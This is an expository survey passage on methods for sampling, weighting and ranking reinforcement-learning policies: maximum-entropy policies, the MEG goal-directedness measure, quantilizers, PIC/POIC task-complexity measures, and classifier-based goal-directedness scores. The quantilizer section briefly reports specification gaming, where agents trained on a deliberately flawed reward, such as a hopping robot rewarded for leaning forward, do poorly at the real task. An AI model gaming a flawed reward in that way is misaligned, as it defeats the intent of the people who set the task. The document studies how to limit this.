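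A policy's weight depends on its expected return, but the return from a single episode also depends on luck. Suppose one policy always earns 0.5 and another earns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. With β = 5, exponential weighting gives the safe policy 62% of the weight. If we instead take the exponential of each episode's return and then average, the risky policy gets 83%, because the exponential magnifies its occasional high returns. Tolpin shows that some earlier forms of planning as inference average the exponentials in this way, and therefore give different answers when rewards are random.

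### Maximum-entropy policies

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also uses exponentials and an inverse temperature, but it produces a single stochastic policy instead of a distribution over many policies. It maximises the expected return plus 1/β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. The solution satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

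V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ_a exp(βQ(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

The first equation is the same as in ordinary planning. The second replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth maximum, which is larger by between 0 and (ln A)/β, where A is the number of actions. The third gives the probability of each action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) state the finite-horizon version in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and note that exactly one policy satisfies the equations when the entropy term has a positive weight. Value iteration with the smooth maximum finds this policy about as quickly as ordinary value iteration finds an optimal one, and has the same difficulty with compact tasks.

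In a task with a single decision, the two approaches give every action the same probability. They can differ when the agent returns to a state, as Tolpin shows with a small example. One action ends the game with a reward of 1. The other gives no reward and either returns the agent to the start, with probability ρ, or ends the game. The two deterministic policies have values of 1 and 0, so at β = 1 exponential weighting gives the rewarding one 73% of the weight whatever ρ is. The maximum-entropy policy also takes the rewarding action 73% of the time if ρ is 0. If ρ is 0.9, it does so only 22% of the time, because each return to the start adds entropy through another random choice. The agent still gets the reward in 74% of games, since it usually has several chances.

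The entropy term can make an agent avoid its goal. On the ten-cell floor at β = 10, an agent that moves at random forever collects a discounted entropy bonus of 1.39, more than twice the 0.6561 it would earn by taking the shortest route from the start to the prize. Reaching the prize ends the game, so the agent stops collecting the bonus. In a cell next to the prize, the maximum-entropy policy therefore enters the prize cell only about 5% of the time, while an agent that acts at random enters it 25% of the time. At the same β, exponential weighting over deterministic policies puts 78% of the weight on policies that reach the prize.

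A zero-temperature limit can also depend on whether we are choosing actions or policies. Karwowski and Douglas prove that if the action values stay fixed as the temperature falls to zero, the limiting policy chooses uniformly among the best actions in each state. An agent that follows this rule with the optimal action values of the ten-cell floor starts with "up" half the time, though only 20% of the optimal policies start that way.

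*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) uses a distribution over policies to predict human behaviour. In its example, a commuter with three possible routes takes the slower route A four days in a row. A single maximum-entropy policy still predicts the fastest route on the fifth day, because its action probabilities don't depend on what happened before. With a distribution over policies, the first four days count as evidence about which policy the commuter follows, so the prediction shifts to route A.

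Laidlaw and Dragan include stochastic policies, so their distribution covers a continuous space with many dimensions, and choices in different states depend on one another. They approximate it with a neural network that takes a state and a list of random numbers. Each list, kept fixed across states, makes the network behave like a different policy. Training favours high returns and variety among the policies, but the variety is intractable to calculate, so a second network helps to estimate it. In the cooking game Overcooked, the approximation predicted human players much better than a single maximum-entropy policy did, and about as well as a model trained on far more human data. This supports the approximation as a model of people, but doesn't show that the network samples policies in the right proportions.

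### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use maximum-entropy policies to measure how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a given reward function. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how well the best-fitting maximum-entropy policy for that reward function predicts the agent's actions, compared with random guessing. For an agent with policy π and A actions per decision, it is

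MEG(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_t ( ln π_β(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/A) ) ]

where π_β is the maximum-entropy policy with inverse temperature β. A score of 0 means that the reward function is of no help in predicting the agent.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy does too, and the score is 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is ln 2, or 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. Multiplying the rewards by a constant doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β changes to compensate.

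Unlike Xu and Rivera's measure, MEG doesn't require a sample of near-optimal policies. MacDermott and colleagues prove that each achievable expected return in an MDP has exactly one maximum-entropy policy, so a single number, β, covers every level of competence. As β varies, the fit has no local peaks other than the global maximum, so a program can improve β step by step, solving the soft Bellman equations again each time.

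If the agent's goal is unknown, the program also searches over reward functions, such as those a neural network can represent. That search can stop at a local maximum, so it guarantees only a lower bound on the highest score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along the top row and wind that pushed the agent towards it 30% of the time. The agent received a reward of 10 in the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They computed optimal policies for goals of different lengths, then scored each policy for the true reward function and for the best reward function that a small network could find.

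| Length of the goal in squares | Score for the true rewards | Score for the best rewards found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues attribute the lower scores for longer goals to the larger number of policies that do well, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. But the score for the true rewards rises from 16.8 to 18.9 at the last step. The scores in the last column stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a reward function that includes only those squares predicts its behaviour better. For the one-square goal, the network's average score is below the score for the true rewards, probably because the search missed the best reward function.

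They also tested policies that act optimally except for a random action with probability ε. The score for the true rewards was only 2.4 at ε = 0.1, and below 0.05 at ε = 0.6 and above. One likely reason for the low score at ε = 0.1 is that a maximum-entropy policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies' random actions are as likely to move towards the cliff as away from it. The score for the best rewards found was still 26.1. A low score for the intended reward function therefore doesn't show that an agent has no goal, or even that it usually chooses bad actions.

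MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that computing MEG may be intractable in large environments. MEG also depends on which states the agent visits, so two policies that differ only in their first action can have very different scores.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer uses the ranking of policies instead of their exact values. Given a base distribution over policies, a q-quantilizer ranks the policies by value and draws at random from the top fraction q. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper* (2015) introduced the idea, which Jessica Taylor had proposed as a safer alternative to maximising a reward function that omits something people care about.

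*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) formally defines a quantilizer. If q is 1, the quantilizer follows the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it picks the best policy that the base distribution can produce. It never makes any policy more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. MIRI notes that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution. This holds even if nobody can say what the cost consists of, as long as it is never negative.

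To approximate a 0.1-quantilizer, a program can draw 1,000 policies from the base distribution, estimate their values and pick one of the best 100 at random. It doesn't need to know the optimal value, and changing the rewards doesn't affect the result if the policies' ranking stays the same. The number of draws depends on q (here 0.1) and the desired accuracy, but not directly on the number of states.

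Being in the top fraction doesn't make a policy near-optimal. On the ten-cell floor with a uniform base distribution, the top 1% consists of about 10,486 policies. Only 5,764 policies reach the prize, so the other 45% of the top 1% are failures that are included because of ties. The top 0.1% contains only optimal policies. On the floor with fifty columns, a quantilizer that returned only optimal policies would need as many draws as rejection sampling.

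A better base distribution makes good policies less rare. Carey used human demonstrations in three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed reward. In one, a hopping robot received rewards for leaning forward, but its real task was to move forward without falling. Carey built quantilizers by ranking the recorded episodes by the flawed reward and training networks to imitate the best ones. Agents trained only to maximise the flawed reward did poorly at the real task in all three environments, and the quantilizers outperformed them.

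The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car out of a valley and at video pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, because there the flawed reward could overstate performance but not understate it. The guarantee also assumes exact draws from the top fraction, which Carey's networks only approximated. For the hopping robot, there were only about 38 episodes to imitate, the top 1% of the 3,835 recorded.

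## Random and trained policies as stand-ins

Weighting and ranking policies both require a set of policies to start with. When an environment has too many states to list an action for each one, researchers usually use neural networks with random or trained weights. Both kinds of network are far easier to obtain than a uniform sample of near-optimal policies. But networks with random weights are rarely near-optimal in hard tasks, and samples of trained networks over-represent the policies that the training method tends to find.

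### Random weight guessing

Random weight guessing involves no learning. A program draws a network's weights from a chosen distribution, called the prior, and runs the network as a policy for many episodes without changing the weights. It records the returns, then starts again with new weights. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu introduced this protocol in 2020 to analyse benchmark tasks, and *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) sets out its steps.

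The protocol produces three plots. The first shows how many networks reach each average return, the second sorts the averages from worst to best, and the third shows the variance of each network's returns against its average. If some random networks come close to the highest possible return, the task is trivial. If networks with middling averages have a high variance, they succeed in some episodes and fail in others. Furuta and colleagues say that Oller and colleagues studied only classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole, for which two layers of four units were enough.

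If we replace the network with a table of actions and draw every table with equal probability, this becomes the additive estimation of the density of good policies from the section on counting. It has the same weakness when good policies are very rare.

### Policy information capacity

Furuta and colleagues turned the plots into a number, the policy information capacity (PIC). It measures how much a network's weights reveal about its return:

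I(R; Θ) = H(R) − E[H(R | Θ = θ)]

Here R is the return of an episode, Θ is the network's weights, and H is entropy. The first term is the uncertainty about the return when we don't know the weights, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once we know them.

Suppose half of all networks win every episode and the other half lose every episode. The first term is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the second is 0, so PIC is 0.69. If every network instead wins half its episodes by luck, both terms are 0.69 and PIC is 0. The weights then have no effect on the win rate, so training can't improve it.

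A variant called policy-optimal information capacity (POIC) replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable for whether the episode was optimal. An episode with return r counts as optimal with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the highest possible return. The temperature η is a free parameter, which Furuta and colleagues set to the value that maximizes POIC.

In a toy task with five states, PIC and POIC both fell as the reward moved further away. PIC was 0.087 when the reward was one step away, 0.064 at two steps and 0.050 at three. Furuta and colleagues then compared the measures with the average scores of learning algorithms on 12 benchmark tasks, including simulated walking robots. The correlation was 0.807 for POIC, 0.372 for the variance of the returns and −0.349 for their entropy. PIC matched the algorithms' scores less closely than POIC.

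With only 12 tasks, the 0.807 is imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.94. In a separate test, Furuta and colleagues tried 16 reward functions in each of two tasks. Both PIC and POIC correlated positively with one learning algorithm's performance.

A task can have a low capacity and still be easy. On the ten-cell floor, 0.55% of deterministic policies reach the prize. If we draw policies uniformly and ignore discounting, as Furuta and colleagues do, both PIC and POIC are 0.034. If we replace the prize with a pit worth −1, the optimal policies are the 99.45% that avoid it, but both measures are still 0.034. They depend on how evenly the policies divide between success and failure, so they are low when nearly every policy succeeds or nearly every policy fails.

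### Robot arms with a known order of difficulty

Benchmark tasks differ in so many ways that it is hard to notice when a measure ranks two of them wrongly. So Nkhumise and colleagues built six similar tasks whose order of difficulty they could predict. In each task, a simulated robot arm has to move its tip to a random target. The arm has one link of 1 metre, one link of 1.65 metres, or two links with a combined length of 1.65 metres. A longer arm magnifies errors in its joint angle, and a second joint makes the motion harder to control.

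Each arm had a version with dense rewards, which rise as the tip approaches the target, and one with sparse rewards, which are −1 at every step until the tip is within 5 centimetres of it. Nkhumise and colleagues trained a standard learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, on all six tasks and found the order of difficulty they expected. With dense rewards, the algorithm took longest on the two-link arm, and with sparse rewards it couldn't solve that arm's task without an additional technique.

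They then drew 10,000 random networks, ran each for 500 episodes and calculated both measures. Higher values should mean easier tasks, so the values should fall from row to row within each kind of reward, as the tasks get harder.

| Rewards | Arm | PIC | POIC × 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | One link, 1 m | 4.005 | 2.628 |
| Dense | One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 4.105 |
| Dense | Two links | 4.200 | 0.725 |
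| Sparse | One link, 1 m | 0.085 | 1.958 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.65 m | 0.071 | 1.197 |
| Sparse | Two links | 0.046 | 0.946 |

With sparse rewards, PIC and POIC both rank the tasks correctly by difficulty. With dense rewards, PIC completely reverses the order, and POIC ranks the long single link as easier than the short one. POIC also ranks the two-link arm as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones. When Nkhumise and colleagues added an obstacle to the two-link task with dense rewards, the algorithm learned more slowly, but POIC was higher than for any other dense-reward task.

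These results are consistent with the correlation of 0.807, since a measure can track large differences among varied tasks and still rank similar ones in the wrong order. But people who design a training curriculum or adjust a benchmark often need to compare similar tasks.

Nkhumise and colleagues suggest that random networks cover too little of the space of policies and that the measures don't account for exploration during training. The way PIC is estimated may be another cause. The program sorts returns into 100,000 bins, but each network plays only 500 episodes. If every return were pure luck, spread evenly over the bins, the true PIC would be 0. The entropy of all the returns together would be about ln 100,000, or 11.5, but the estimated entropy for a single network can't exceed ln 500, or 6.2, because 500 episodes fill at most 500 bins. The program would therefore report a PIC of about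 5.3.

The values for dense rewards in the table are all below 5.3, so they may consist largely of this error. Nkhumise and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times and found that the differences between tasks were statistically significant, but resampling doesn't remove a systematic error. With sparse rewards, an episode has at most 51 possible returns, so the error is much smaller, at most about 0.05, but still not negligible next to PIC values between 0.046 and 0.085.

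### Random weights and random behaviour

Sampling a policy's weights uniformly, or from a normal distribution, doesn't sample policies uniformly. Suppose an agent stands at one of ten positions, numbered 1 to 10, and its policy has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂. It moves right at position x if θ₁ + θ₂x is positive and left otherwise. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies, but this formula can produce only 20 of them, because the agent's choice can change at most once along the line.

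The 20 policies are also far from equally likely. If we draw θ₁ and θ₂ independently from a standard normal distribution, 78% of the draws give a policy that takes the same action everywhere. A uniform draw would give such a policy 0.2% of the time from all 1,024 policies and 10% of the time from the 20. The two most common policies are each more than 220 times as likely as the rarest.

These proportions depend on details that seem unimportant. If we number the same positions from −4.5 to 4.5, the formula can still produce the same 20 policies, but only 14% of the draws now take the same action at every position. A larger network can represent many more policies, but its architecture and prior still determine how often each one is drawn.

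Furuta and colleagues call this dependence on the prior the biggest limitation of their measures. In their toy task, a search succeeded sooner when it started from a prior with a high POIC than from one with a low POIC, so the measure reflects the region around the starting point as much as the task. They pooled 56 combinations of architecture and prior to represent the choices practitioners make, but the pool is no closer to a uniform distribution over policies.

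Nkhumise and colleagues tried several other priors and network sizes on one of their tasks, and the distribution of returns hardly changed. This suggests that standard networks have similar biases in that task. It doesn't show that any of these networks samples behaviour evenly, since very different policies can earn the same return.

### Turning a classifier into a ratio

Xu and Rivera need policies that are good for random reward functions, so random weights are not enough. Their goal-directedness score divides a policy's probability under reward sampling by its probability under uniform policy sampling. The denominator is easy to calculate because it is one divided by the number of policies. Calculating the numerator would require finding out how many reward functions make the policy optimal.

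They avoid this with a classifier. A program tosses a fair coin for each example, produces a policy by reward sampling if it lands heads and by uniform policy sampling if it lands tails, and records which method it used. It then trains a classifier on these examples to estimate the probability c that a given policy came from reward sampling. By Bayes' rule, the correct value is

c = ½P_reward(π) / (½P_reward(π) + ½P_uniform(π))

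where P_reward(π) and P_uniform(π) are the probabilities that the two methods produce the policy π. The halves cancel, so

1 − c = P_uniform(π) / (P_reward(π) + P_uniform(π))

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the score:

c / (1 − c) = P_reward(π) / P_uniform(π)

A classifier output of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a neutral score of 1, and an output of 0.9 to a score of 9.

High scores are very sensitive to small errors in c. If a policy's true score is 205, as for the optimal policies on the ten-cell floor, c should be 0.995. An output of 0.99 is almost as good for telling the two kinds of policy apart, but it gives a score of 99. Xu and Rivera recognise that outputs close to 0 or 1 cause numerical problems, and suggest splitting the comparison into smaller steps. For example, to score sparse reward sampling against uniform policy sampling, one can multiply the score of sparse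 against ordinary reward sampling by the score of ordinary reward sampling against uniform policy sampling.

They also suggest an intermediate method that draws a random value for every state, then draws a reward function consistent with those values and takes the optimal policy for it. Because the values are already known, finding that policy requires no planning. However, the method would produce a different distribution of policies, so it could serve as a step in the comparison but not replace reward sampling.

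### Ten states and four actions

Xu and Rivera first tested the classifier on 10,000 random deterministic MDPs with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every state had at least one self-loop, an action that leaves the agent where it is. They computed optimal policies for half of the MDPs and drew random policies for the rest. The main text describes comparing sparse reward sampling with uniform policy sampling, but the chart's caption names ordinary reward sampling. Separate charts in an appendix compare sparse reward sampling with each of the other two.

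The most useful clue was how often a policy chose a self-loop, followed by how many other states the agent could reach directly from the states it visited. Policies from reward sampling had fewer self-loops and kept more states within reach. This makes sense because an agent that stays in one state forever collects the same reward at every step, and it can usually earn more elsewhere. Combining several clues raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a neural network did no better than logistic regression.

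A classifier given only such clues cannot score policies individually. If its only input is the number of self-loops, every policy with two self-loops gets the same score, which estimates how much more often reward sampling produces such policies than random sampling does. The result agrees with the theorems of Turner and colleagues about keeping options open, but the score may miss other differences between optimal and random policies.

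The classifiers could not reliably separate sparse from ordinary reward sampling with these clues. Xu and Rivera also found less structured MDPs harder. They gave every action random transition probabilities and solved the resulting MDP for 10,000 random reward functions. No optimal policy came up more than three times, so they concluded that the distribution was roughly uniform. This test is weak because an MDP with ten states and four actions has over a million policies, and 10,000 draws spread evenly over just a tenth of them would also usually contain no policy more than three times.

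### A taxi and a language model

Xu and Rivera next tested Taxi, a game in which a taxi picks up a passenger on a small grid and takes them to their destination. They replaced the usual rewards with random ones and trained policies with Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience. They trained 50 policies on ordinary random rewards and 50 on sparse ones, which gave a noticeable reward in only 1% of states. The classifiers were networks that also took in the game's layout, and they learned to tell the two groups apart.

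The classifiers then rated policies from outside these groups, with mixed results. Those that compared ordinary reward sampling with uniform policy sampling gave high ratings to policies trained on the game's real rewards, as expected. But the ratings rose when Xu and Rivera randomly changed half of the actions that left the taxi in place, although this should usually make a good policy worse.

In another check, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions at random so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the ratings, but they stayed about the same. Swapping every action with its neighbour in the game's numbering (north with south, east with west, and picking up with dropping off) also had no effect. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably responding to how often a policy stays in the same state, and they describe the Taxi results as inconclusive.

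Taxi has only 500 states and six actions, so finding optimal policies by value iteration is tractable, although they call it intractable in this setting. With deterministic moves, a sweep of value iteration takes about 3,000 operations. At their discount factor of 0.99, about two million operations would reduce the largest error a thousandfold. Taxi would therefore be a good place to compare trained policies with exact optimal ones and measure how much the training method distorts the sample.

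In the last test, Xu and Rivera varied the training signal instead of using random reward functions. They fine-tuned some copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on every token (a word or part of a word) in the solutions to school maths problems, and other copies on only one or ten random tokens per solution. They treated the first as dense training and the second as sparse, and trained a classifier on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally.

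The classifier also worked on models fine-tuned with a different set of maths problems. Its sparsity ratings were highest for models trained on one token, lower for those trained on ten and lowest for those trained on all tokens. Its accuracy for the dense models was above 70%. In a preliminary test, it labelled a model trained on human-style preferences between answers as sparse about 66% of the time.

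These results show that the amount of text used in training has a detectable effect on the model, but it is unclear whether that effect has anything to do with goals. A model trained on one token per solution gets much less information from each problem, so the classifier may be detecting how much the model changed. Xu and Rivera also warn that the classifier may have learned quirks of their fine-tuning process, since they tested only one kind of model.

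### What training does to the sample

In small MDPs where every transition has its own random reward, replacing the optimal set with a single computed policy loses almost nothing. Exact ties between actions have probability zero in these MDPs, so each reward function has only one policy that is optimal from every state. Sparse rewards create ties because many routes pass through no rewards. Rewards that depend only on the state, as in the Taxi test, also create ties between any two actions that lead to the same state.

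Xu and Rivera gave the unrewarded states in Taxi tiny random rewards so that fewer policies would be equally good. This breaks many ties, but it doesn't choose evenly among the tied policies. If every cell of the two-row floor with fifty columns has a tiny random reward and we ignore discounting, the first and last columns are each the best place to move up about 8% of the time, while each of the two middle columns is best 1.3% of the time. A uniform draw would pick each column 2% of the time.

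This is because neighbouring routes share nearly all their cells. A route that moves up one column later replaces one cell in the top row with one in the bottom row. Each one-column delay therefore changes the total reward by a small random amount, like a step in a random walk. Such a walk is more likely to reach its highest point near the start or the end than in the middle.

Training adds its own biases, because it doesn't choose uniformly among the actions in cells the policy doesn't reach from the start. On the ten-cell floor, a learner that practises from every cell until it makes no mistakes always ends up with one of the 64 policies that are optimal from every cell, which are only 1.25% of those that are optimal from the start. A learner that practises only from the start may rarely visit some cells, and its actions there may depend on its initial settings or on the order in which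 the program lists the actions.

Trained near-optimal policies also differ from uniformly sampled ones in which mistakes they make. Xu and Rivera suggest stopping training early as one way to get a policy within a chosen tolerance. Such a policy makes most of its mistakes where the learner has had little practice, whereas a policy drawn uniformly from the near-optimal set can fall short by the same amount in any other way.

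A classifier can use these differences to score well by detecting signs of training if every example of reward sampling comes from training and every example of uniform policy sampling comes from a random number generator. Its output would then measure how closely a policy resembles those trained with Q-learning, even if other policies did just as well on the same rewards.

Training both groups in the same way, as in the comparison between sparse and ordinary rewards, removes part of this problem. Xu and Rivera noticed that the estimated action values were much smaller after training on sparse rewards, so they showed the classifier only the chosen actions. To reduce the problem further, they used a second method, tree search, to produce half of the policies in each group. But the two kinds of reward can still affect the same training method differently. When rewards are sparse, for example,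 a learner may have nothing to guide its choice in many more states.

### Different networks with the same policy

Training a network repeatedly from different random weights produces many different networks, but it may not produce many different policies. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) studies networks that behave identically but differ internally. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" to describe how many models can fit the same data equally well but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter.

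Gross and colleagues start with a program that computes an optimal policy for a small MDP and lists its action in every state. They train several networks to imitate this list, each from different initial weights. For each network, another program then records every state an agent following that network can reach from the start state, and the probability of every transition. Two networks with identical records behave exactly the same way, even if the environment is random. Comparing a few episodes would not show that two networks behave the same way, because the same policy can succeed in one episode and fail in the next.

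For the networks that match, Gross and colleagues measure how strongly each input affects the output. They found groups of networks that always choose the same action but differ in which inputs affect them most. For example, one network might depend mostly on the remaining fuel and another mostly on the agent's position. A hundred trained networks could therefore be a single policy, and a researcher who treated them as a hundred independent samples would greatly overestimate how much of the near-optimal set they covered.

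The matching records cover only states that the agent can reach. On the ten-cell floor, the 5,120 optimal policies would produce five different records, one for each shortest route. Whether two networks count as the same therefore depends on whether we compare their weights, their full tables of actions or their behavior from the start state. A sample that is uniform over one of these is generally not uniform over the others.

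The hidden differences can matter when the environment changes. Gross and colleagues found that combining networks from a matching group could be more robust to such changes than using one network alone. The differences are also a problem for classifiers that read a network's activations, like the one for Llama-2-7B. Such a classifier may give different scores to two networks with the same policy, even though they have the same goal-directedness under Xu and Rivera's definition.
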